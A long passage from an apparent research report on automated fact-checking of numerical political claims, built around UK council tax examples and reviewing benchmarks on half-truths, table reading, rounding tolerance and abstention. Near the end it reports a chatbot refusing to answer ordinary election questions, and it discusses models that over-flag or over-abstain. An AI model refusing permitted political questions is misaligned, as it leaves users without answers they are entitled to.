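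Reform's own figure is accurate, within limits. Full Fact's *Did Reform UK break its promises on council tax?* lists the rises in the nine upper-tier councils where the party had a majority, from 1.99% in Durham to 4.99% in North Northamptonshire. They average 3.94%, compared with 4.75% for Labour, 4.89% for the Conservatives and 5.49% for the Liberal Democrats. Reform left out Doncaster, where it had most of the councillors but the mayor was Labour, and including it would have lowered the average to 3.75%. Adding the three councils that Reform ran without a majority raises the average to 4.33%, mostly because of an 8.98% rise in Worcestershire. Reform has the lowest average in every version. These are simple averages, which give a small council the same weight as Kent, so they describe councils' decisions better than they describe what residents pay.

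Reform also claimed that its nine councils had delivered a £45 million "reduction in taxes", but all nine put council tax up. The £45 million appears to be the extra that residents would have paid if every council had raised the tax by 4.99%. A second claim was that some Reform councils had delivered a "real terms tax cut". Full Fact accepted this for Durham, Lincolnshire and Leicestershire, with inflation at around 3%. Durham's 1.99% rise was well below that, but Leicestershire's was 2.99%, which would not be a real-terms cut if inflation were 2.9%.

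### Kinds of omission

Most of the omissions in these cases belong to one of five kinds, and each needs a different calculation:

| What is missing | Example | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Other charges | Wandsworth froze one element while the bill rose by 3.1% | The whole bill |
| Reliefs that have ended | Business tax rates fell, but some firms lost a discount | The amount due after reliefs, in both years |
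| Inflation | A charge frozen in cash loses about 3% of its real value in a year | The change in real terms |
| Population | The total raised from council tax in England grew by 6.1%, partly because the tax base grew by 1.2% | The amount per person or per home |
| Rules that differ by area | Districts have a lower limit than counties | Separate figures for places under the same rules |

An omission doesn't always favour the speaker. Wandsworth's full bill rose by almost exactly the rate of inflation, so it hardly changed in real terms. The council could accurately have said so, and residents would have learned more about the cost of the tax than they did from the word "frozen".

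Claims about American taxes can have the same gap. A claim about the share of tax that rich Americans pay is incomplete if it counts only federal income tax, because many people who owe little of that tax still pay payroll, sales and property taxes. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) tests a checking system on another American claim, "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher", which leaves out a comparison. Bills had risen, so an ordinary automated checker called the claim true. But the evidence also showed that electricity rates had risen significantly faster under Obama's predecessor, George W. Bush, which made the increase weak evidence against Obama's economic policies in particular.

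### How a model could look for an omission

A prompt such as "is anything missing?" gives a model very little indication of what to look for. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested an easier version of the problem by giving 14 models an original document and a copy with parts removed, then asking what was missing. This was difficult even for the leading models of mid-2025. When the researchers marked each gap in the copy with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A blank row in a form may help a fact-checking model in a similar way, by giving it a visible gap to respond to.

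For a claim about a tax, a checker can base the form on the official definition. MHCLG lists the authorities whose charges may appear in a council tax bill, so the form can start with a row for each authority and one for levies. For each row, the model records the amount in both years, who sets it and who pays it. Recording who pays is most important for levies. If the model left this out for the commons levy, it would add £41.38 to every bill, even though about four fifths of the borough's tax base lies outside the levy area.

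The model should then add up the rows and compare the sum with a published total. In Wandsworth, the borough's charge and the GLA's charge add up to exactly the published £1,020.35, so this comparison alone would suggest that nothing was missing. But the sum is £7.86 below the £1,028.21 average, and looking for the source of that difference leads to the levy. Checking the sum against two different totals is an easy way to find a charge that only some people pay.

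Claims that don't concern a bill may have no official list of parts, but a checker can look at what others reported about the same events. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) presents a system that finds what a news story omits by comparing it with related coverage. When no related coverage is available, the system has a language model suggest the missing information, and one version gives the model a list of common types of omission. The five kinds in the table above could serve as such a list for statistics, though the model would still need to find the figures to check its suggestions.

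The model must also infer what the audience would conclude, since that determines which total to calculate. This may be the easier part. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on misleading public messages, giving them the claim and some context without the full evidence. The models could often identify how readers would probably interpret a message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when that depended on omitted information. So a model might correctly infer that "frozen" suggests an unchanged bill and still miss the GLA's increase until it looks up the charges.

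### Experiments on half-truths

None of the published experiments described here covers local levies or requires a model to reconstruct a tax bill from its parts. The closest evidence comes from tests on half-truths, which are accurate claims that mislead because of what they omit.

Tang, Wang and Tung built the largest of these tests from 14,994 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They treated PolitiFact's "Mostly True" and "Half True" ratings as half-truths, because the organisation uses both for accurate claims that need more context. Their system, TRACER, takes the verdict of another checker and reconsiders it in several steps. Applied to Wandsworth, the steps would go roughly like this:

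1. Separate the evidence that the claim already contains (the frozen general element) from the evidence it leaves out (the precept, the GLA's charge and the levy).
2. Infer the intended conclusion, which is that residents' bills will not go up.
3. List the assumptions behind that conclusion, for example that no other part of the bill is rising.
4. Suppose that each assumption is false, and ask whether the conclusion would become less likely. Discard the assumptions that make no difference.
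5. Find the omitted evidence that bears on the remaining assumptions, and reconsider the verdict.

A second system, RADAR, uses a debate. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, gave three copies of a model different roles. A "Politician" makes the best case for the claim, a "Scientist" looks for missing or selective evidence, and a "Judge" decides when to stop and gives the verdict. All three see the same evidence. The table shows results on the 2,000 test claims, with scores from 0 to 100. The first row is a checker that simply calls everything false:

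| Checker | Evidence | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for half-truths | F1 for true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | None | 75.1 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 |
| HiSS (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Supplied | 78.3 | 59.4 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| HiSS with TRACER | Supplied | 81.9 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 46.6 |
| RADAR (GPT-4o mini) | Supplied | 83.6 | 70.8 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| RADAR (GPT-4o mini) | Found by search | 77.7 | 63.3 | 56.5 | 45.6 |

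HiSS is a checker that splits a claim into parts and verifies each one. Adding TRACER, which infers the speaker's intended conclusion, raised the share of half-truths it caught from 38% to 67% without increasing the share of false alarms among its "half-true" verdicts. This large improvement suggests that inferring the intended conclusion is worth the effort. The accuracy figures are much less impressive, because three quarters of the test claims are false.

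The supplied evidence came from PolitiFact's articles, with the final ruling removed, so a journalist had already found the missing context and the model only had to recognise its importance. The test in RADAR's last row is more realistic because the system had to search for evidence, but it searched a fixed collection of 41,952 documents.

With evidence found by search, RADAR's accuracy was 19 points higher with debate than without it when it used GPT-4o mini, but less than 6 points higher when it used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. RADAR did much worse at recognising selective evidence on AVeriTeC, a test of claims checked against the open web, where its F1 for the category "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" was only 23.8.

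*Debating the Unspoken* analyses 50 of RADAR's mistakes. In 28 of them, RADAR failed to apply an explicit limit in the claim, such as a date, a percentage range or a restricted population. In another 15, the meaning of a key term shifted during the debate. A debate about "council tax" could fail in both ways, with one side discussing the borough's charge and the other the whole bill. Setting the definition and the figures before the debate would probably prevent some of these errors.

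These models are all small or old, but even a much better one couldn't recognise a half-truth if its search didn't return the missing figure.

### Asking for context that changes nothing

Every claim leaves something out, so a checker that looks hard enough for omissions can find fault with any claim. Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. When TRACER skipped step 4 and treated all the assumptions as important, it became slightly better at catching half-truths, but false positives lowered its macro-F1 from 65.7 to 61.7. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect in RADAR, where the critic's minor objections could turn a "true" verdict into "half-true". In a trial on 150 claims with Llama 3 8B, adding a third debater lowered the F1 for true claims from 46.8 to 30.0.

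Longer reasoning can have the same effect. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested open models on news previews, each a headline and a picture, alongside the full article. The models had to decide whether the preview would give readers a wrong impression. Half of the 1,000 test previews were misleading, according to labels on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 had agreed. The table compares standard models with versions that reason at length before answering:

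| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% |

The small model caught many more misleading previews when it reasoned at length, but it also flagged many more fair ones. The large model gained nothing from the extra reasoning and wrongly flagged almost five times as many fair previews. Training helped more than longer reasoning. After Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to compare what a reader would understand from the preview with what the article supports, it caught 88% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 16% of the fair ones.

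A newer model has shown the same tendency on political claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were. At the study's chosen threshold, the model flagged 92% of the claims rated false or mostly false, but also 48% of those rated true or mostly true. With equal numbers of each, about a third of the flagged claims would be ones that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true. Some of those flags might be fair, because two thirds of the claims in that group were only "mostly true", a rating that Tang, Wang and Tung count as a half-truth.

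A better rule is to raise an omission only if it would change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, proposed such a rule for a related problem, where software extracts a sentence from a longer text and loses some of its context. They write a second version of the sentence with as much context as possible, gather evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts match, the missing context usually didn't matter, but they note that a matching verdict can rest on evidence about the wrong thing, such as another person with the same name.

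For a political number, the missing context usually comes from outside the text, but a checker can apply the same idea by calculating the result with and without each omitted item. Here is the Wandsworth claim, understood as "your bill will not go up":

| Omitted item | Effect on a Band D bill in 2026-27 | Would it change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| GLA charge | £20.13 more | Yes |
| Care precept | £10.15 more | Yes |
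| Commons levy | £1.28 more, in the levy area only | Not once the other two are included |
| Inflation of about 3% | Almost no change in real terms | No, because "frozen" suggests a cash amount |

If the other charges had stayed the same, the levy would have raised some bills by £1.28 a year, or about 0.1%. The claim that bills were frozen would then have been literally false for those households, but few people would call it misleading. A checker therefore needs to set in advance the largest difference it will ignore, and use the same limit for every party.

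How much the levy matters also depends on the question. It barely affects whether bills rose, but if a Band D household near the commons asks a chatbot for this year's bill, the correct answer is £1,061.73. An answer of £1,020.35, which omits the levy, would be about £41 too low.

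## Reading tables and doing the arithmetic

Even with the right table and dates, a checker still has to pick the correct figures and combine them properly. Newer language models more often take a real figure from the wrong place than make an arithmetic error, which is rare and easier to notice.

### How a table looks to a model

A model usually receives a table as text. Software writes out one row after another with a mark between the cells, and the model splits the result into tokens, which are short pieces of words and numbers. Part of the council tax release from MHCLG would look something like this:

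```
| Year                         | 2025-26 | 2026-27 |
| Parish precepts (£ millions) | 859     | 942     |
| Tax base (millions)          | 19.348  | 19.572  |
```

A person can find the year for 942 by looking at the top of its column. A model reading the table as text has to work out that 942 is the third item in its row and match it to the third item in the heading row, 2026-27. That is easy in a table this short, but in a long one the headings may be thousands of tokens away. Converting a table to text can also lose merged cells, indentation and two-level headings.

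Row labels can also repeat. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) uses a table from a mining company's sustainability report. The claim is that reused water made up 55.82% of the company's operational water use across all years. The table has two rows called "Operational water use", one under "All Operations" and one under "Mining Operations". Reused water came to 1,099,107 megalitres over the seven years, which is 55.82% of the total for all operations (1,968,929) but 74.8% of the total for mining operations (1,469,271). A model could also use the right cells but calculate a percentage for each year and average the seven results. That gives 55.76%, so a checker that compared two decimal places would reject a correct claim.

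### Common errors, with council tax examples

The figures in the right-hand column below come from the council tax release or follow from it by simple arithmetic. The middle column shows what a model could report after one error.

| Error | What a model might report | What the release supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong row | District councils charge £1,802 on average | £222. The £1,802 is for county councils, one row up |
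| Wrong column | Districts raised their own charge by 3.7% | 2.5%. The 3.7% includes parish precepts |
| Missed footnote | The average police charge in England is £297 | The £297 leaves out London, where the Mayor's policing charge is £334 |
| Wrong unit | Parishes will raise £941,644 | £942 million, because the table is in thousands of pounds |
| Percent for percentage points | The share of authorities using their maximum rise fell by 5.5% | It fell from 76.8% to 71.4%, which is 5.5 percentage points or 7.1% |
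| Wrong denominator | 37% of authorities used the full adult social care precept | 93%, or 142 of the 153 that can charge it |
| Skipped row | 251 authorities used their maximum rise | 274. The lower figure omits the fire authorities |
| Double counting | The Greater London Authority charges £1,021 | £511, which already includes £334 for policing and £176 for other services |
| Faulty sum | £2,392 is £122 more than £2,280 | It is £112 more |

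Simple tests catch some of these errors. Adding up the column and comparing the result with the published total will reveal the skipped row. A plausibility check should catch the wrong unit, since £941,644 shared among England's 8,902 precepting parishes is only about £106 each. But neither test will catch 3.7% or £297, because both are real figures of a sensible size and don't make any total wrong. As with database codes, the best protection is for the checker to print the row label, column heading, unit and footnotes beside every figure it uses.

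Confusing percent with percentage points can distort a claim about a tax rate. If a rate goes from 20% to 22%, it has risen by 2 percentage points, or 10%. A politician who says it "rose by 2%" has understated the rise by a factor of five, but a model may accept the statement because the 2 in the claim matches the 2-point difference between the rates.

### Changing the numbers to test the model

Reading a table correctly is of little use if the model then misses a difference between the table and the claim. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested whether models notice such differences, using evidence in ordinary text so the models did not have to find the right cells. They took 260 true claims and 604 false ones from the QuanTemp collection, gave models the evidence for each, and then altered the numbers in the claims. Some changes, such as writing "twelve" for 12, left a true claim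 true, while others made it false. The models could answer only "true" or "false".

They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The table shows how often four of them correctly judged claims that were true before the change. The Gemini results are for the version without extended reasoning, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

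| Change to the claim | Correct answer | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 80% | 76% | 83% | 87% |
| Same number in words | True | 80% | 77% | 80% | 86% |
| Fair rounding ("about 1000" for 1,025) | True | 69% | 75% | 61% | 72% |
| Fair range ("between 20 and 30 percent" for 25) | True | 55% | 73% | 44% | 70% |
| Number raised by 10% and put in words | False | 73% | 86% | 84% | 69% |
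| Wrong rounding ("about 1200" for 1,025) | False | 89% | 94% | 95% | 88% |
| Range that excludes the number | False | 91% | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| Random number of the same length | False | 91% | 89% | 97% | 91% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | False | 47% | 33% | 55% | 63% |
| Digits hidden behind # signs | False | 19% | 20% | 26% | 11% |

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy dropped by "up to 62%" for leading commercial systems. The drops are measured in percentage points, and some are larger than 62. GPT-4o mini lost 74 points when the digits were hidden. Llama 3.3 70B, with two worked examples in its prompt, fell from 92% to 9%.

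These dramatic results are the least relevant to political claims. The sensible response to a claim with hidden digits is that it can't be checked, but the test didn't allow that answer. The models often filled in the missing number from the evidence and then accepted the claim. They also tended to read an added minus sign as a stray hyphen, as many people would, and that part of the test used only 51 true claims.

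The smaller changes are more worrying, because GPT-5 missed 14% of the numbers that were 10% too high, an error twice the size of the annual rise in council tax. Models also rejected many fair approximations, even though politicians often use round numbers and ranges. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the original true claims but only 44% of those with a fair range. GPT-5 was much steadier, but it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the original true claims, so some of its success with false numbers may come from a general tendency to answer "false".

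Aarnes and Setty then added an altered claim of each kind to the prompt, with a sentence of evidence that contradicted it. Scores partly recovered for both models they tested, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini with extended reasoning rose from 59% to 88% on minus signs, and Qwen without extended reasoning rose from 16% to 68% on hidden digits. But Gemini's score on unaltered true claims fell from 72% to 63%. All the added examples were false claims, so they probably made the models more likely to reject claims in general. In one case, a model treated the gap between a claimed $330,000 and an actual $300,000 as minor without the examples, but as a serious mismatch with them. If the prompt doesn't specify how large a difference matters, the threshold is left to the model.

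### Rounding and tolerance

The one-pound mismatch mentioned earlier shows how to set that limit. MHCLG reports a rise of £111, but its average bills of £2,280 and £2,392 differ by £112.

The same release contains more precise data. The average bill is the total that councils plan to raise divided by the number of Band D equivalent homes:

2025-26: £44,118 million / 19.348 million = £2,280.24

2026-27: £46,806 million / 19.572 million = £2,391.48

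The difference is £111.24, which rounds to £111. But £2,391.48 rounds to £2,391, not the published bill of £2,392, so the calculation seems to have replaced one discrepancy with another.

This happens because the totals and the numbers of homes are rounded too. The figure of £46,806 million could stand for anything from £46,805.5 million to £46,806.5 million, and 19.572 million for anything from 19.5715 million to 19.5725 million. The average for 2026-27 could be anywhere from £2,391.39 to £2,391.56. The ministry, which has the full data, rounded it to £2,392, so it must be at least £2,391.50. By the same reasoning, the average for 2025-26 must be between £2,280.15 and £2,280.32. That puts the rise between £111.18 and £111.41, so all three published figures are correct.

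A checker can work out its tolerance from the rounding. A figure rounded to the nearest pound can be up to 50p too high or too low, and these errors can add up in a sum or a difference:

tolerance = half a unit for each rounded figure used + half a unit for the rounded result

For the council tax rise, this gives a tolerance of £1.50, made up of 50p for each of the two bills and 50p for the published rise. All the figures are whole pounds, so rounding can explain a mismatch of £1 but not £2. It can also explain why the two parts of the Greater London Authority's £511 charge add up to £510. The same rule covers the national totals in the ministry's summary table, where the parish precepts and the amount excluding them add up to £1 million more than the published total in four of the five years. A checker with no tolerance would report those four differences as errors.

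For a percentage change, the checker can calculate the two extremes:

lowest possible rise = 2,391.5 / 2,280.5 − 1 = 4.87%

highest possible rise = 2,392.5 / 2,279.5 − 1 = 4.96%

The published figure of 4.9% passes this test. A claim of 5.0% would also pass, because 4.96% rounds to 5.0%, but the more precise data give 4.88%, which rules it out. A checker should therefore look for more precise figures before deciding that a claim is within tolerance.

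Accepting anything within a fixed percentage of the official figure is simpler but can let serious errors through. With a tolerance of 5%, a checker would accept last year's bill of £2,280 as this year's, because the two differ by only 4.7%. Even a tolerance of 1% allows an error of £24 in the bill, which is more than a fifth of the £111 rise. If the claim is about a change, the tolerance has to be small compared with that change.

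How much tolerance a checker should allow also depends on the speaker's wording. "About £110" and "nearly 5%" describe the rise fairly, but "over 5%" is wrong, though the true figure is only 0.12 percentage points below 5%. Words such as "over", "record" and "lowest" set exact thresholds, and a checker shouldn't apply its tolerance to them. For example, the ministry's claim that 4.9% was the lowest rise in three years depends on a gap of 0.1 points from the previous year's 5.0%. The national totals give rises of 4.88% and 5.03%, so the ranking holds.

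Tolerance can also hide an incomplete total. Saha and colleagues describe a claim that a company had increased a credit facility to $750 million. The evidence showed $460 million drawn and $269.2 million still available, or $729.2 million in all, and the checking model rejected the claim. The researchers call this excessive precision because companies often round. But $729.2 million rounds to $750 million only if the company rounds to the nearest $50 million. More likely, the two amounts don't make up the whole facility, since guarantees often tie up part of a credit line. A wider tolerance would have produced the right verdict for the wrong reason, and would also have accepted genuine errors of the same size.

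### Reading the table compared with running code

In an executable check, the model writes a query or program and software runs it. This should remove arithmetic errors, and a program doesn't accidentally skip or repeat entries in a long column, but how much the check helps depends on the table.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, compared four ways of checking claims against tables small enough to read as text. The model could answer at once, reason step by step in words, query the table with SQL, or write Python. These are GPT-4o's accuracy scores with a plain one-sentence instruction:

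| Tables | Immediate answer | Step by step | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (TabFact, 400 claims) | 73.2% | 87.8% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Scientific papers (MMSci) | 82.1% | 87.7% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Public health websites (PubHealthTab) | 90.6% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| Computer science papers (SciTab) | 65.0% | 69.2% | 64.1% | 63.4% |

Code had a small advantage on the first two sets and a clear disadvantage on SciTab. The differences on the public health tables mean little, because that test had only 180 claims. When the researchers examined 20 of the mistakes Qwen3-32B made on SciTab when using Python, they traced 14 at least partly to problems in the data, including vague claims about "significance", claims that needed information missing from the table, and wrong labels.

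They also found that using code introduced mistakes. The Python programs often began by retyping the table or assigning individual cells to variables, and a model can copy a number wrongly. A program that loads the statistical office's own file avoids this. Some of the Python also compared numbers too strictly, so it needs the same tolerance rules as any other checker. With SQL, the model sometimes tested only one part of a complex claim.

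When reasoning in words, Qwen3-32B sometimes assumed that a higher number was better and marked claims about lower error rates as false. A model could make the same mistake with unemployment or waiting times.

Even flawless code will answer the question the model gave it. Suppose a politician says that parish councils add £100 to the average council tax bill in England. A model could write either of these calculations:

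```python
941_644_000 / 9_436_400    # 99.79
941_644_000 / 19_572_000   # 48.11
```

Suppose a politician claims that the average parish precept on a Band D home in England is £100. A model could check this with a program that divides the total of parish precepts by the number of Band D homes, counting either all homes in England or only those in areas where a parish charges a precept. The arithmetic is correct either way, but the claim is about all of England, so the answer is £48. A model that counted only the homes in areas with a precept would wrongly confirm the claim. The ministry's table of parish precepts makes this mistake easy, because it contains the smaller number of homes and already gives the average as £99.79. Rerunning the program or checking its arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem.

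*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examined how faithfully programs reflect the wording of a statement. Four open models wrote statements about invented tables of 15 rows, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". Each model then wrote Python to test its own statements, with access to the column names but not the values. People judged the statements for a sample of 30 tables per model and agreed with the programs 91.2% of the time. Agreement ranged from 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model tested.

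In 172 of the 211 disagreements, a program had called a true statement false. Some programs treated "most" as if it meant "all". Others required both halves of an "X or Y" statement to be true. At least eight reported that no rows broke the rule and still returned "false". A program with the first fault would reject the claim that most English authorities used their maximum council tax rise, because 110 of the 384 did not, even though 274 did.

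Dividing the work among several models is another possible safeguard. In Saha and colleagues' system, one model plans the check, a second carries it out in words, and a third reviews the result and can send it back. On SciTab, this raised the macro-F1 of Llama 8B from 0.53 to 0.65. But the reviewer in that version was a different model with 20 billion parameters. When Llama 8B did all three jobs, its score fell to 0.45, so the improvement probably came more from the stronger reviewer than from dividing the work. Qwen 235B, the largest model tested, scored 0.71 with the system and 0.73 when it reasoned step by step without it. The extra reviewing also increased the time needed to check 300 SciTab claims with Mistral 7B from 4 minutes to 110.

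### ClaimDB, where reading is impossible

Many official datasets are far too large for this choice to arise. In August 2025, for example, Donald Trump said that Washington, D.C. had 41 homicides per 100,000 people. The city's police publish a file that lists crimes one by one. The homicides are best counted with a program, and calculating the rate also requires a population figure from another source.

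Theologitis and colleagues cite that claim as a reason for building CLAIMDB, which tests how well models check claims against large databases. It has 53,368 claims about 80 databases, on subjects including schools, crime, finance and sport. The database for the average claim has 11 tables and would be about 110 million tokens long as text, while the models that accept the longest inputs can take in one or two million.

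The claims are synthetic, and the researchers made them in five steps:

1. They started with about 11,000 questions from BIRD, an existing collection in which trained annotators had written a SQL query for each question.
2. They kept questions whose queries combine a lot of data, for example by averaging, ranking or joining at least three tables, and dropped any with more than ten rows in the answer. About 6,500 remained.
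3. They ran each query to get the exact answer.
4. GPT-5 turned each answer into claims that it supports, claims that it contradicts, and claims that the database can't settle.
5. Three models from other companies reviewed every claim, and an objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. About 14% of the claims went.

The labels' accuracy depends on the original queries and GPT-5's wording. One of the paper's examples starts from a question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the claim is about "K-12" enrolment, which normally includes kindergarten. The label may still be right if the database column covers K-12, but a change of population like this could reverse the verdict on a political claim. People checked a sample of 150 claims and found four with problems, all of which the three models had also caught. Four is too few to show how many bad claims the models missed among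 the rest.

The main test used about 1,000 claims, split evenly among the three labels. Each of the 30 models could run up to 20 SQL queries per claim. The best, GPT-5 mini, was right 82.7% of the time, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 3 Flash with 80.1%. Seventeen models scored below 55%. When GPT-5 mini had to rely on memory, without the database, it scored 36.7%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

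Most of the stronger models' mistakes came from requesting the wrong data or misinterpreting the results, not from broken code. GPT-5 mini's queries ran successfully 93% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 99%, and the failed queries were spread evenly between right and wrong verdicts. The best models typically made four to eight queries per claim. Longer sessions tended to go worse, partly because a single careless query can return hundreds of thousands of tokens and bury the useful results. Limiting the number of rows returned would prevent some of that.

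GPT-5 mini also tended to reject claims. It caught 95% of contradicted claims, but 29% of its "contradicted" verdicts were wrong, and it recognised only 75% of the true claims. The OECD checker described earlier and the Python programs that Eida and colleagues tested had the same tendency. Anyone using such a system on politicians' claims should inspect the query behind a "false" verdict before publishing it.

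### Too few abstentions, or too many

A third of the claims in the test had no answer in the database. Besides opinions and what-if statements, these included claims about things that it didn't record, such as homeschooling in a database of school enrolment. The models' handling of these claims explains much of the difference in their scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of unanswerable claims it recognised | Share of its abstentions that were correct |
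|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 78% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 68% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 67% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (open) | 74.0% | 86% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 52.1% | 94% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | 11% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 41.6% | 95% | 38% |

The top three abstained too rarely. When they did abstain, they were almost always right, but they gave a firm verdict on 22% to 33% of the claims the database couldn't settle. Qwen3 8B, by contrast, often abstained on claims it could have checked. Theologitis and colleagues describe this as a divide between commercial models, which avoid abstaining, and open ones, which abstain too often. That is true of the leading models in each group, but GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial model, abstained more often than most of the open ones.

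For political claims, abstaining too rarely is probably worse than abstaining too often. A needless "not enough information" wastes a reader's time, while an invented verdict can damage a politician whose claim the data neither support nor contradict. One remedy is to require the model to name the column that measures each part of the claim before it runs a query. If a claim is about homeschooling and the model can't find a column for it, the model has a concrete reason to abstain.

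### Old, scanned and complicated tables

CLAIMDB's databases are large, but a program can query them directly. A lot of older official data exists only as scanned pages, and some countries still publish current figures as tables inside PDF files.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests models with 133 questions on US Treasury Bulletins, a series that covers nearly a century and contains over 26 million numbers. For 62% of the questions, the model must go beyond basic arithmetic, for instance by fitting a trend line, and 11% need figures from at least three bulletins. Units also vary between tables. A March 1941 table of customs duties is in thousands of dollars, while a March 1980 table of public debt is in millions, so a model that assumed the same unit for both would misread one of them by a factor of a thousand.

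Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all scored below 5% from memory. With access to the documents, the systems tested averaged 34.1%. Converting the pages into a structured form beforehand improved scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 34% to about 40%. This suggests that some errors arise when software turns a page into text, before the model does any reasoning.

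*TreasuryQA Bench* (October 2026) is closer to how an office might use these systems. Its 70 questions ask for exact figures from Treasury publications dating from 1793 to 2024. With web search switched off, the model has to find the right file in an online document store, read the scan and calculate the answer. The researchers ran ten systems three times on each question and consider the test far from solved. The weakest system, GPT-5.6 Terra, solved 16.7%. A wrong answer can come from a missed file or a misread digit as easily as from a bad calculation, so it is hard to judge arithmetic alone from these scores. They are also a poor guide to how well a model would check a claim about this year's council tax, because the ministry publishes open data on it that a program can load directly.

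### What newer models have fixed

Small models have improved quickly at this work. On CLAIMDB, GPT-4o mini, from 2024, scored 44.5%, and its successor GPT-5 mini, from 2025, scored 82.7%. The share of unanswerable claims that OpenAI's small model recognised rose from 11% to 78%. Over the same period, Anthropic's small model went from 67.5% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 80.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The test included none of the largest commercial models, and the newest model tested dates from late 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may score higher than 82.7%.

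Strong models can now nearly always write a query that runs. When Du and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a 2025 open model, use SQL on SciTab, its queries ran only 42% of the time. The small commercial models wrote queries that ran 93% and 99% of the time on CLAIMDB's much larger databases, though the two tests differ in other ways too. Stronger models also handle numbers written as words better. When Aarnes and Setty tested such numbers, GPT-4o mini caught 57% of those that were 10% too high, and GPT-5 caught 86%.

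Choosing the right cells has improved less. In the Dutch test described earlier, even GPT 6 sometimes picked the wrong codes when it had the right tables.

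## Reaching a verdict and testing the complete checker

A checker that has found the right figures still has to turn them into a verdict, and the available labels affect both what readers learn and how well the checker scores. Two-way scales offer only "true" and "false". Three-way scales add a middle label, such as QuanTemp's "conflicting". PolitiFact has six: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. Four of the claims discussed earlier might come out like this:

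| Claim | Two labels | Three labels | PolitiFact's six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4.9% council tax rise is the lowest in three years | True | True | True or Mostly True |
| Wandsworth froze council tax for the fourth year running | Either | Conflicting | Half True |
| More people were in work in November 2021 than before the pandemic | False | False | False or Mostly False |
| Bills would have risen faster under the other party | None fits | None fits | None fits |

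More verdict labels don't always help. PolitiFact reserves "Pants on Fire" for false claims that are also ridiculous, and official statistics can't show whether a claim is ridiculous. On a three-way scale, a middle label such as "conflicting" may be given both to a speaker who gets one of three figures wrong and to one who gets all three right but leaves out a fourth, although the first claim needs a correction and the second needs context.

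The checker can avoid this problem by giving separate verdicts on the wording and on what it implies, as the business rates claim also required. It first determines whether any published series could settle the claim, and abstains if none could. It then tests the wording, within the rounding tolerance. If the wording passes, it recalculates with the alternative dates and the omitted items, and checks whether the listener's likely conclusion still holds. Wandsworth's claim passes on the wording if "council tax" means the main element of the borough's charge, but fails on the conclusion because every full bill went up. "Accurate but misleading" describes that result better than "half true", which could suggest that half the numbers were wrong.

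Researchers often merge labels before scoring, but they disagree about where "Mostly True" belongs. A model's answer of "Mostly True" when PolitiFact said "Half True" counts as wrong on the six-label scale but right on any scale that merges the two. Exact-match scoring on six labels penalizes this near miss as much as calling a true claim "Pants on Fire", so a six-label test should also report the average distance from the reference label.

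### When to abstain

A scoring rule can encourage a checker to abstain when it should. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong verdict costs c points. If p is the chance that the verdict is right, giving one is worthwhile only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong verdict, the checker should give a verdict only if it is more than 75% sure. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. These thresholds work only if the checker's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that verdicts it is 75% sure of are right about 75% of the time.

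A checker abstains because the evidence doesn't settle the claim, while a chatbot may refuse to discuss a political topic even when the evidence is plain. For example, when researchers put 100 questions about the 2024 UK general election to three chatbots, Google's Gemini often declined to answer, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. A test that counts refusals as abstentions would reward a chatbot for avoiding politics.

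### How far professional fact-checkers agree

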